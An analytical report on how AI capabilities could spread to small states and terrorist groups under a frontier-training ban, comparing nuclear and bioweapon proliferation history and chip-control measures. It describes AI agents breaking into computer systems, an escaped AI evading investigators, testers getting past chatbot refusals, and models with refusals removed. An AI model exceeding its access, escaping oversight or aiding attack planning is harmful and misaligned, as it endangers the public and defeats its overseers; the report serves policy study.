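Israel targeted the German engineers in Egypt's programme through diplomacy in Bonn and assassination, according to a review in Middle East Quarterly of Owen Sirrs's history of the programme. Sirrs regards the Germans as the programme's "center of gravity", and they were also its weakest point. A Swiss court convicted two people who had tried to make Goercke return home by approaching his daughter. JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There* gives the Germans' own estimate that about 500 of them were still working on Egyptian rockets and jets at that time. Israeli pressure had ended German participation by mid-1965,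 and Egypt cancelled the programme in 1967.

Egypt tried to build a serious missile force by hiring foreign designers, but got one only in 1973, when the Soviet Union sold it finished Scuds. The AI equivalent of buying the missiles is downloading a model, which needs no seller's permission and no foreign staff.

Egypt tried again in the 1980s, in a joint missile project with Argentina and Iraq. This time it relied on Abdel Kader Helmy, an Egyptian-born rocket scientist with American citizenship and a security clearance, who obtained restricted American technology. After his arrest in June 1988, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the project was unlikely to be completed without him and his associates. A programme that depends on a few outsiders can progress quickly, but it can also collapse if it loses them.

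### What one insider could do

Abdul Qadeer Khan approached Pakistan himself, without being recruited. He was a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch company that helped to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Later that year his employers gave him advanced designs to translate, and he had 16 days of unsupervised access to them. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers, according to Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*.

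The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the blueprints, because Pakistan could use it to find sellers of what it could not make. Within eight months Khan had his own laboratory and control of the enrichment programme. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978 and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. So a talented insider with stolen designs, a list of suppliers and a determined government behind him still needed about ten years.

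Khan then began to sell. He reportedly ordered twice as many components as Pakistan needed and exported the surplus through the network he had used for importing. His customers got very different results:

- Iran received more than 2,000 components by 1995. The International Institute for Strategic Studies concluded that Khan's sales helped Iran to make significant advances, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran* reports.
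- Libya reportedly paid more than $100 million for centrifuges, parts and a weapon design. It had no working enrichment plant when it gave up the programme in December 2003.
- North Korea may have traded missile technology for enrichment equipment. Khan visited at least 13 times, but the details remain unknown.
- Iraq appears to have turned down an offer in 1990 because it suspected a trap.

The U.S. State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) says that Khan's network let countries "leapfrog" the slow stages of a weapons programme. Dennis, however, doubts that anyone in Libya could have used what Khan was selling, and thinks the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill. Iran had many more trained engineers, which probably explains much of the difference.

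Khan's career makes the small number of Soviet defectors less reassuring. He worked in a Dutch subcontractor's office, helped to arm Pakistan and then supplied up to three other countries. The National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed American bomb secrets to Moscow, could do damage without emigrating. A policy that keeps 99 per cent of specialists at home could still fail because of one person.

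Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started work, because he was asking about matters outside his job. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that they could keep monitoring him. Western services then apparently did not notice at all when he switched from importing to exporting.

### The terrorist groups that tried

The Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo shows what a group can do with educated people and a lot of money. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the research, and his team interviewed former leaders of the cult, some on death row.

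Aum Shinrikyo chose the scientists for its weapons programmes from people who had already joined for religious reasons, rather than recruiting them as a government would. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work on viruses, but he had no practical experience with bacteria, which the programme needed. Another senior member was a physician. The cult attempted biological attacks several times between 1990 and 1993. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, as far as anyone can tell these attempts harmed no one, and even members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well.

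Aum's biological programme failed, but its chemical programme, which had the same money and the same kind of recruits, was more successful. In 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explained the contrast by saying that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas trained chemists can work more from written instructions.

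Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, is wary of taking comfort from this. The cult made many mistakes that a more competent group might avoid, and it kept trying after each failure. Police took samples in 1993 after neighbours complained of a smell, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. But the arrest of three leaders in 1990 over a land purchase so alarmed the cult that it dismantled its weapons facilities and lost about two years.

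Al-Qaeda came closer to recruiting weapons scientists. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden met two retired members of Pakistan's nuclear establishment, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, in Afghanistan, where they ran a relief charity, and they discussed nuclear weapons, among other things. Pakistan detained both men that autumn, and neither was a weapon designer. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* notes that terrorist groups sought expertise and materials in the 1990s but finds no evidence that they benefited from the nuclear black market.

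The meeting shows that ideology can give a group access to scientists whom money would not attract. The two men were sympathetic to al-Qaeda and had a charity as cover and a reason to be in the country, so al-Qaeda did not have to search openly for experts. But it had no uranium or factory, and within three months it had lost its safe territory.

Public alarm may also encourage such groups. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group took an interest in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying they were easy to make. Aum's leader came to suspect that American warnings were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses both remarks, and one contributor, Alexander Montgomery, wonders whether governments should simply let such groups keep wasting their time.

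### Why documents were not enough

These cases fit a theory from the sociology of science that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make this argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. If all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of what had been lost.

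Physicists on the Manhattan Project underestimated how much work designing the bomb would take. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a colleague not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent.

Dennis gives more examples. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's documents and still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans, who had started without any. In 1952 the United States founded a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, and gave it everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests failed, partly because the newcomers insisted on novel designs. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and some of the material in 1982, but this did little to speed up Pakistan's own programme. Even at the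 height of the Cold War, only about 50 Americans had the full judgement of a weapons designer, which took each of them roughly ten years to acquire.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, extends the argument from individuals to organisations. She argues that management, teamwork and trust decide whether a programme can use the knowledge it has. Secrecy makes all three worse because it keeps people from sharing what they know. A Soviet factory in Kazakhstan received full instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon, but could not produce it until a team from the original institute came to work there. Even then, adapting the process to the new site took three more years, as she recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*.

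She adds that a team holds knowledge that no single member has, and that this knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. A recruiter who hired one AI engineer from each of ten companies would get a team with no shared way of working, while ten people who had already trained a model together might start work within weeks.

The theory has critics, including some who accept most of it. In the 2016 roundtable on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, Jacques Hymans agrees that biological weapons are very hard to make but objects that she never defines success. When anthrax leaked from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviets did not yet have a proper weapon by their army's standards, but the leak might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Terrorists have lower standards than armies, so armies' disappointing results are less reassuring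 than they seem. Hymans and Montgomery also ask how a programme as badly run as the Soviet one managed to produce anything.

Other critics think the skill barrier falls over time. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already eroded part of it. Dennis believes in the barrier, but he notes that laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA reliably and now buy a machine that does it.

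An American experiment in the 1960s also counts against the strongest version of the theory. Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public sources, and they succeeded, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. But they only had to produce a design on paper, not make the fissile material or build the weapon, the stages at which most programmes lost years.

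Dennis seems broadly right to conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but rarely stops a determined state. North Korea, for example, eventually built nuclear weapons.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The weapons cases are least useful as a guide to copying. According to Dawn, the International Atomic Energy Agency worried that Khan's network had passed on much of its material in electronic form, which could give it an unlimited number of customers. But Khan's blueprints were only instructions, and each customer still needed a factory to make anything from them. The weights of an AI model are the finished product, so anyone who copies them needs only enough chips to run the model.

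A trained model is also more like the DNA machine than the technician, because people can use it without the skill its developers needed to train it. The tacit-knowledge theory therefore gives reason to expect that outsiders would struggle to train a better model, but not that they would struggle to use one they had downloaded or stolen.

The difficulty of recruiting scientists is a weaker barrier to the spread of AI than it was to the spread of nuclear bombs, because AI skills are civilian and widespread. The United States had 50 bomb designers during the Cold War, while the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and many more researchers could learn the work. Most of these people have never held a security clearance or lived in a closed city. After a ban, many would continue working on permitted kinds of AI, so their skills would fade more slowly than those of bomb designers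 whose laboratories had shut.

A team with enough chips could also rebuild missing skill by trial and error much faster than Pakistan or Iraq could. An AI engineer can run a small experiment in an hour and see whether the error went up or down, whereas a bomb designer might wait a year for a test, which foreign instruments could detect. For a state that already had 10,000 chips and a few experienced people, getting from stolen blueprints to a usable result would more likely take two or three years than ten. That estimate is only an inference, because no state has yet tried this in secret and under a ban.

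The comparison with nuclear weapons is much closer if a state or group lacks the chips. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which very few places can make, and a scientist without either can do little beyond design work. A frontier training run needs thousands of advanced chips, which also come from very few factories. Libya's purchases and Egypt's recruitment of Germans are therefore relevant to AI, because both governments acquired expertise or designs without everything else the work required.

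AI chips are harder to control than uranium. Manufacturers have sold millions of them, almost all for ordinary business, and anyone can rent them by the hour. Physics also sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If outsiders working alone improved the efficiency of their methods by a factor of 1.2 to 2 a year, the number of chips they needed would fall by a factor of 2 to 16 over four years. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because they wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a hidden stock of uranium lasts indefinitely.

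The nuclear comparison fails altogether for small models. Biological weapons never had an ingredient as scarce as uranium, which is why Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* treats skill as the main obstacle to making them. Running a downloaded model on a gaming computer takes no scarce material and little training. The failures of Aum's biologists are therefore a poor guide to whether a terrorist group could run one, but a better guide to what would happen when the group tried to carry out the model's advice in a laboratory.

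## What small states and terrorist groups could each achieve

Under a ban, rich states with large data centres would be the outsiders best able to build advanced AI, but they would also have a lot to lose by trying. Terrorist groups are much harder to deter, but they could only use and adapt models that others had trained. The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of actor, assuming that the United States and China have stopped and that nobody uses force against the outsider.

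| Actor | Use a model | Adapt a model | Train one near the frontier | Build superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich state with large data centres | Yes | Yes | Probably, within a few years | Possible during a long ban, but nobody knows what it would take |
| Sanctioned state | Yes | Yes | Only with thousands of smuggled chips or a patron's help | Very unlikely alone |
| Poor state without sanctions | Yes | Yes | Unlikely, for lack of money and staff | Very unlikely |
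| Terrorist or criminal group | Yes | Yes, or it can download one that somebody else has adapted | No | No |

### A rich state: the United Arab Emirates

The Emirates has been making its own models for several years, with a lot of foreign help. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter open-weight model. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using chips rented from Amazon. By the usual formula, training took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 a year later. DeepSeek's model was far more capable, so the Emirates was short of good methods as well as chips.

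In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model. They made it by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras. These projects show that the UAE can adapt models well and train a medium-sized one on rented hardware, but not that it could train a frontier model alone.

The United Arab Emirates may soon have enough chips to train a frontier model. OpenAI said in May 2025 that the first 200 megawatts of a new data centre in Abu Dhabi should open in 2026. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is enough power for about 143,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in eight days. If the ban had stopped the largest training runs from growing beyond 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same chips could match them in about six weeks.

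However, G42 was to build the site while OpenAI and Oracle operated it. Washington could order both American companies to stop, and the Emirates would then have to seize the building and run it without spare parts. Better methods could make up for the chips that failed. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 66 per cent would still work after four years. If methods improved by a factor of only 1.2 a year, those chips could then achieve about 1.4 times as much as the full set could at the start.

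Experienced staff would be harder to seize, so the Emirates would have to recruit them. Politics would probably be the country's main constraint. It depends on the United States for chips and weapons, and its largest data centres are easy to find from the air. A ruler who wanted only prosperity might gain more by complying with the ban and asking for a reward.

### A sanctioned state: North Korea

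North Korea could afford a large cluster if it found a seller. In February 2025 the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. At the market price, 10,000 H100s would have cost about a fifth of that, though smugglers would charge more. That many chips is only 1.5 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China. With cooling, the cluster would draw 14 megawatts, which even a country short of electricity could set aside.

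Running those chips would be a bigger problem, since no supplier would help and few North Koreans can have experience running anything similar. The country has not publicly shown a competitive language model, and the AI it does show is mostly military. In March 2025, its state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI.

Stealing a finished model would suit North Korea better. Its hackers are among the most successful of any small state's, and it also has people inside foreign companies. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at American technology firms. Such a worker at an AI company or one of its suppliers might be able to get access to the weights. With a model the size of Kimi K3, North Korea could run about 40 copies on 1,000 H100s. For a government that gets part of its income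 from hacking, those copies would be more useful than a three-year training run on the same chips.

A small state might also get help from a patron. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already exchanging military knowledge through a network. China would have to stop sharing AI if it signed the ban. If Russia did not sign, it could lend North Korea engineers or time on its chips.

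Pressure would work less well on North Korea than on the Emirates, because sanctions already cut North Korea off from most trade and bombing a country with nuclear weapons is very dangerous. The Emirates, which has the chips, is therefore the easier of the two to stop. A ban would be harder to enforce if a single state had a large stock of chips and either nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them on its behalf.

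### When a state arms a group

A sponsor can give a terrorist group things it could never buy. Kempkey and colleagues find that wars spread skills to armed groups mainly when members travel to the fighting to train or when a state equips a proxy. Anyone can download software, but groups that gain skills in these ways also learn to use it against an enemy who is trying to stop them.

The best evidence on armed groups concerns drones. Cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Ukraine reportedly sent the Syrian rebel group HTS about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators, although HTS had been making its own drones since 2019 and the help seems to have made only a modest difference. So far the groups have gained human skill this way, and there is no sign yet of AI capabilities reaching them by the same routes.

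Help can also reach groups the original sponsor didn't plan to support. Iran has long armed and trained the Houthi rebels in Yemen. By 2026 the Houthis had allied with al-Shabaab, a Somali group tied to al-Qaeda, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in the Counter Extremism Project's *Eye on Extremism* (2026).

A state sponsor could share a strong AI model with a terrorist group by handing over the weights or by giving it remote access. The sponsor could never get the weights back, and the group could copy them for its allies or use them against the sponsor. Remote access would let the sponsor cut the group off, but records of the group's use would prove the sponsor's involvement in any attack. A government that fears retaliation would be more likely to share narrow tools, such as drone software, than to do either.

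This sort of help matters only if the sponsor's model is better than those the group can download. Under a ban, it would have to be a stolen closed model or one trained beyond the level at which the ban froze development. A group might also get such a model without anyone in power deciding to provide it. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2024 National Academies conclusion that nuclear terrorists would need a state's complicity, a failure of its controls or the failure of the state itself. A secret AI project's weights could reach a group in any of those ways, and they are much easier to carry off than a warhead because they are stored in a file.

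### How terrorist groups use AI now

In 2023, Islamic State issued a guide to using generative AI securely, according to the Soufan Center, a security research organisation that ADF Magazine (2026) cites. A media group associated with al-Qaeda announced an AI workshop in February 2024. Most early reports were about propaganda.

The most detailed evidence of AI use in combat comes from north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions, one of which is now Islamic State West Africa Province. Both factions used AI for weapons, tactics, security and reviews of past missions, and had special units for it. One former fighter told her that foreign trainers had gathered the top people in a room and demonstrated a chatbot with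 a projector, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich writes that former terrorist group members said AI played an important role in teaching them to arm drones. They had also asked it how to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches. A former commander said AI appealed to them because "trial and error can kill you." Juelich also reports that the Houthis used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write guidance software for a rocket, which a human engineer would otherwise have done.

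Former members can describe what they asked the AI and whether they liked its answers, but they cannot know how the same attacks would have gone without it. Nobody has compared their units with others that did not use AI. Still, the groups kept paying for units and training, which suggests that their leaders found the tools useful. Juelich held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, so former members were describing weaker models than today's.

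None of these uses has produced a mass-casualty attack. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that some interviewees said the group had earlier considered weapons capable of one. Juelich takes this as a warning about chemical and biological weapons, though the group's actual uses of AI were conventional.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal policy for Congress, tried to plan attacks with the hosted chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four at first refused some requests or removed information, but GAO investigators got usable material from each in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The investigators judged the resulting plans largely viable. In a separate test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, almost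 a third of responses gave meaningful help, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*.

The GAO did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that Anthropic pointed out this omission. Some answers were wrong, including one that proposed a date when the target event was not taking place. The investigators filled gaps with outside sources and with experience that many plotters would lack. The test is good evidence that determined users can get past the safeguards, but poor evidence of how much they gain by it.

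Sceptics think terrorist groups will gain little from AI. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* finds that AI makes some terrorist work quicker and easier, but that there is little evidence so far that it makes groups much more capable. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects groups to rely on commercial and open tools, with effects that build up over time but do not revolutionise terrorism. Broekaert and Clarke draw on the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists adopt technology that is cheap, simple, easy to hide and available off the shelf. Chatbots on phones fit that description, unlike data centres, and this supports the judgement that groups will use and adapt models but go no further.

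By contrast, Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens, though it accepts that officials exaggerated the danger of biological weapons after 2001. One reason it gives is that the alarm now comes from the AI industry and not from politicians. This suggests the warnings are sincere, but they could still be wrong about what happens in a laboratory.

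In Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to work out how a disaster might happen and made nine predictions that events could prove wrong. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the first to involve an open-weight model or a badly protected closed one, and sees a credible risk within a year or two, if not already.

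A group would not need its own specialists to adapt an open model. Casper says that removing a model's refusals costs at most a few thousand dollars, and that Hugging Face already hosts about 15,000 models with their refusals removed. He is most confident about hacking, because the abilities of the leading closed models are well established and open models follow about six months later. In October he thought an open model might match the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by around Christmas. If a ban that covered releases began before then, most groups would never get such a model, but if it began a month afterwards, they could keep the copies they had already downloaded.

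### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues use a simple formula to separate the ways AI could make terrorism worse:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often groups try to carry out a catastrophic attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the harm done by a successful attack. Aguirre, Gershovich and colleagues (2025) break cyberattacks down in much the same way, but separate the number of attackers from how often each one attacks.

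The table gives Kempkey and colleagues' estimates of how likely each factor is to rise, first in the near term and then as AI advances. They use a British intelligence scale on which "unlikely" means 25 to 35 per cent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75 and "highly likely" 80 to 90.

| Source of the change | Attempts | Success | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and technology from war zones | Unlikely, then still unlikely | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then realistic possibility |
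| AI help with planning | Realistic possibility, then likely | Realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then realistic possibility |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Realistic possibility in future | Realistic possibility in future | Realistic possibility in future |

These judgements are about the direction of change, not its size. They also assume that groups get sufficiently capable AI, which a ban might prevent. The row on coordination has the least evidence, because there is no known case of AI enabling groups to cooperate when they could not have done so before.

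AI helps plotters plan because it can answer questions and adapt its advice to the materials they have, which a printed manual cannot do. A human expert can also do this, but might be an informant. Kempkey and colleagues argue that a chatbot offers the same flexibility without that risk, so people who could never find an accomplice may now start plotting. This applies more to a downloaded model than to a hosted one, whose owner can read the conversations and call the police.

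Making attacks more severe is harder, since a plotter with a perfect plan still has to obtain materials, build something that works and use it without being caught. Bomb-making manuals have been easy to find for decades without leading to a wave of sophisticated attacks. AI agents could change this by doing some of the work. They already find weaknesses in computer systems and break in with little human help, but they still cannot get past chemical sellers' checks on customers or place a device inside a guarded building.

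Modest increases compound because the factors multiply. As an illustration, if AI raised attempts by half and the success rate by 40 per cent, expected harm would be 2.1 times as high even if each successful attack were no worse. If severity also rose tenfold, expected harm would be 21 times as high. A ban on frontier training could stop new models from raising severity, the factor that could increase most, but it could not undo any rise in attempts or success from models that groups already had.

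### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The severity of attacks could rise most with biological weapons, which are also where AI's help has been tested most carefully. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

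The participants had five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Nobody told the participants how to do any of the tasks or which materials to use. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), which was not a significant difference.

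AI did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the people who had it, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those who did not, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, people with AI were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

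Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main result. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished instead of four, twice the five in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Hong and colleagues' results therefore rule out a dramatic improvement from mid-2025 models in these conditions, but not a doubling.

The trial was easier in some ways and harder in others than what a terrorist group would face. A real group would have to find its own laboratory and materials without attracting attention, and would still have to turn any virus it produced into a weapon. But it could take years instead of weeks, divide the work among several people and choose members with scientific training, as Aum Shinrikyo did. A trial of novices working alone provides little evidence about what AI could do for a biologist trained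 in the wrong speciality.

Later models are better, and tests without laboratory work show larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial where Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.5-fold and the smaller Sonnet 4 improved it 1.7-fold, while several earlier studies had found no significant help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) finds that frontier models can reduce the expertise needed for much of the work of designing viral proteins, though it does not measure how much this helps people of different skill levels.

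All three results concern planning or design, and the laboratory trial suggests that such gains shrink when people have to do the work by hand. Nobody knows how much they shrink with the models of late 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the American developer's new model with Kimi K3 as a help to novices planning a biological weapon, and concludes that neither gave material help. The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because the sample was small, one participant's result was very unusual and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has started laboratory trials with stronger models. Until somebody publishes such results, it would be a mistake to treat the 2025 trial as reassurance about models that terrorists could download in 2027.

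### Losing control by accident

Most governments that could train a powerful model do not want to kill large numbers of people. The greater danger from a rich state outside the ban is that it trains a system it cannot control, through carelessness rather than malice. Terrorist groups do want to cause harm, but they could not build such a system.

Companies with far more experience have already lost control of AI agents on a smaller scale. Harvard Gazette reports that in 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of business and government computer systems. A small state's team would have fewer specialists and no outside reviewers, so it would probably be worse at containing an equally capable model. But its model might be weaker, which would limit the damage.

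War would make carelessness more likely. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that a government in a small war may deploy AI before testing it properly, and may give it work that officials or officers would normally do. Fighting also makes it harder to notice that a system is misbehaving and to switch it off. They regard this as the most speculative part of their analysis and put no numbers on it. Under a ban, the leaders of a secret project would also have to admit that it existed before they could warn anybody that its model had escaped.

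An escaped AI would also be harder to trace than a terrorist cell. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that investigators usually look for an adversary's associates, messages and motives. An AI agent has no such network, and its aims depend on training that outsiders may be unable to examine. It might also gather the resources it needed in hours, whereas a human campaign takes weeks or months. In June 2026 the paper judged that existing systems had not fully shown the necessary abilities but were fast approaching them.

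The risk depends on the number of projects as well as the care each one takes. Suppose, for illustration, that any project training beyond the frozen frontier had a 2 per cent chance each year of losing control of a dangerous system. Over ten years, the chance of at least one project losing control would be 18 per cent with one project and 64 per cent with five independent projects. A ban that removed the American and Chinese companies but drew in several less experienced outsiders could lose much of its benefit.

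The threat of retaliation does little to prevent accidents, because they aren't deliberate. Other governments would have to threaten retaliation for the training itself, and carry it out before they could know whether the model was dangerous.

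## Measures to stop proliferation under a ban, and their costs

Most governments would rather stop a forbidden training run by withholding what it needs than by bombing the data center. They could try to keep chips, methods, skilled people and finished models away from outsiders. Each measure would slow some outsiders a lot and others hardly at all, and much of the burden would fall on people who don't want to build superintelligence.

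### Tracking chips from the factory

AI chips are easiest to control at the factory, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies make most of the special memory they use. Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put inspectors at these points in the supply chain and track every new AI chip until it was installed in a registered data centre. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

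Members could buy AI chips under supervision, while non-party states would normally get none. Members would find chip-making equipment harder to obtain than chips, and each sale would need the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Its factories could supply a forbidden project for much longer than the few years that chips last.

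These controls would most delay a state that has no chips. Scher and colleagues think that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. A poor state with no supplier would be in a similar position. The controls would do little about the roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents that third countries already hold, at least until those chips wore out.

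The draft also restricts sales of other advanced chips to non-party states, which would affect ordinary people there because the definition is broad enough to include the processors in most modern phones and laptops. The coalition could authorise such sales but would have to track them. In member states, data centre owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified that it had been destroyed.

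Smugglers have already evaded simpler controls. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a company in Southeast Asia allegedly ordered $2.5 billion of servers at their direction, and that at least $510 million worth went to China. The FBI says the men forged documents and set out fake equipment for auditors to count. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said the alleged conduct broke its rules.

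Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the whole $2.5 billion order at about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of the servers reached China within about two months. At the same price, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for almost three clusters of 10,000. In another case, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has shown where the other 50,000 or so are.

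Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of diverted chips are eventually discovered, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. Investigators usually find out after the chips have gone, but this could still be useful under a ban. If a state bought its chips in ten independent shipments, each with a 25 per cent chance of discovery, investigators would have a 94 per cent chance of learning of at least one. They would then know which country to search, which would help if they found out before the training run ended.

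A treaty would need far tighter controls than today's export controls. The median estimate is that about 3 per cent of the world's AI chips are smuggled into China, whereas losing 0.05 per cent would give an outsider 10,000 H100-equivalents. The amount of computing power to control is also growing. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. However, a treaty that China had signed would have a large advantage over export controls, because it would give Beijing a reason to arrest dealers who sell smuggled American chips. Chinese law does not now forbid such sales.

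### Controlling rented chips

A government that cannot buy chips can try to rent them. When the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China, demand moved to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which could rent the same chips to Chinese companies (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from certain countries a significant amount of computing power. These countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for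 most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion.

The restrictions continue to apply after the chips are sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission to start serving a restricted customer, even with chips it installed long before. Sellers must also keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers.

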